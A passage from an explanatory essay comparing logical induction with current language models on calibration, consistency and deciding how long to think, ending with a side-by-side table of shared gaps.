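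The logical induction criterion sets no standard for a model's answers once the contradiction is known, so researchers who wanted to grade them would have to rely on mathematicians' judgment of which answers are reasonable.

### How long to think

Savage wanted a theory that took the cost of thinking into account. Suppose a right yes-or-no decision is worth $100 and a wrong one nothing, and a calculation that would settle the question costs $30. At a credence of 50%, the calculation raises the expected payoff from $50 to $100 and is worth doing. At 95%, it adds only $5, so the reasoner should decide without it. An overconfident reasoner will therefore skip some calculations that are worth doing.

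In real research, the calculation might not settle the question, so the reasoner also has to predict how her own thinking will go. If each attempt had cost money, Khaitan and colleagues' overconfident model would have wasted it on many problems it should have skipped.

Reasoning models control how long they reason, but the experiments on calibration and consistency give little evidence that they do this well, since longer reasoning didn't reliably improve their probabilities.

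People made most of the larger decisions about how to allocate effort in the recent mathematical work. OpenAI put most problems through one fixed procedure and made exceptions for a few, including the zeta result. Nie and colleagues found that searching for specific errors was a better use of computing time than collecting more votes, and they built this finding into OSVerify. The only choice it leaves to the model is when a passage is too short to be worth splitting again.

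A logical inductor has no way of choosing what to think about either.

### The two approaches side by side

The last column of the table marks the gaps that logical induction and language models share. It would be unfair to hold these against the models alone, since logical induction has no solution to them either.

| Requirement | Logical induction | Current language models | Shared gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
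| A credence in any claim within minutes | The algorithm is far too slow | Yes | No, only the theory falls short |
| Credences that match frequencies | Guaranteed in the long run, with no deadline | Often good on familiar problems, poor in the one test on open ones | Partly: neither gives a guarantee for the next claim |
| Credences that agree with each other | Guaranteed in the long run, with no deadline | Simple contradictions persist, and no guarantee that they will disappear | Partly: either can be inconsistent on a given day |
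| Justified confidence in one unfamiliar claim | No guarantee | Overconfident about solving open problems; untested on whether conjectures are true | Yes |
| A rule for how much one new proof should change a credence | The criterion allows different answers | No known rule | Yes |
| Credences that anticipate later credences | Guaranteed in the long run | Experiments cover predictions of success only | No, but the models are untested |
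| Sensible answers to counterpossible questions | Any answer is allowed once the contradiction is exposed | Untested on new cases | Yes |
| Deciding how long to think, and about what | No method | Models choose when to stop, but longer thinking doesn't reliably help | Yes |
| Assurance that a formal statement means what people intended | Takes formal sentences as given | Can find mistakes that experts missed, without any guarantee | Yes |
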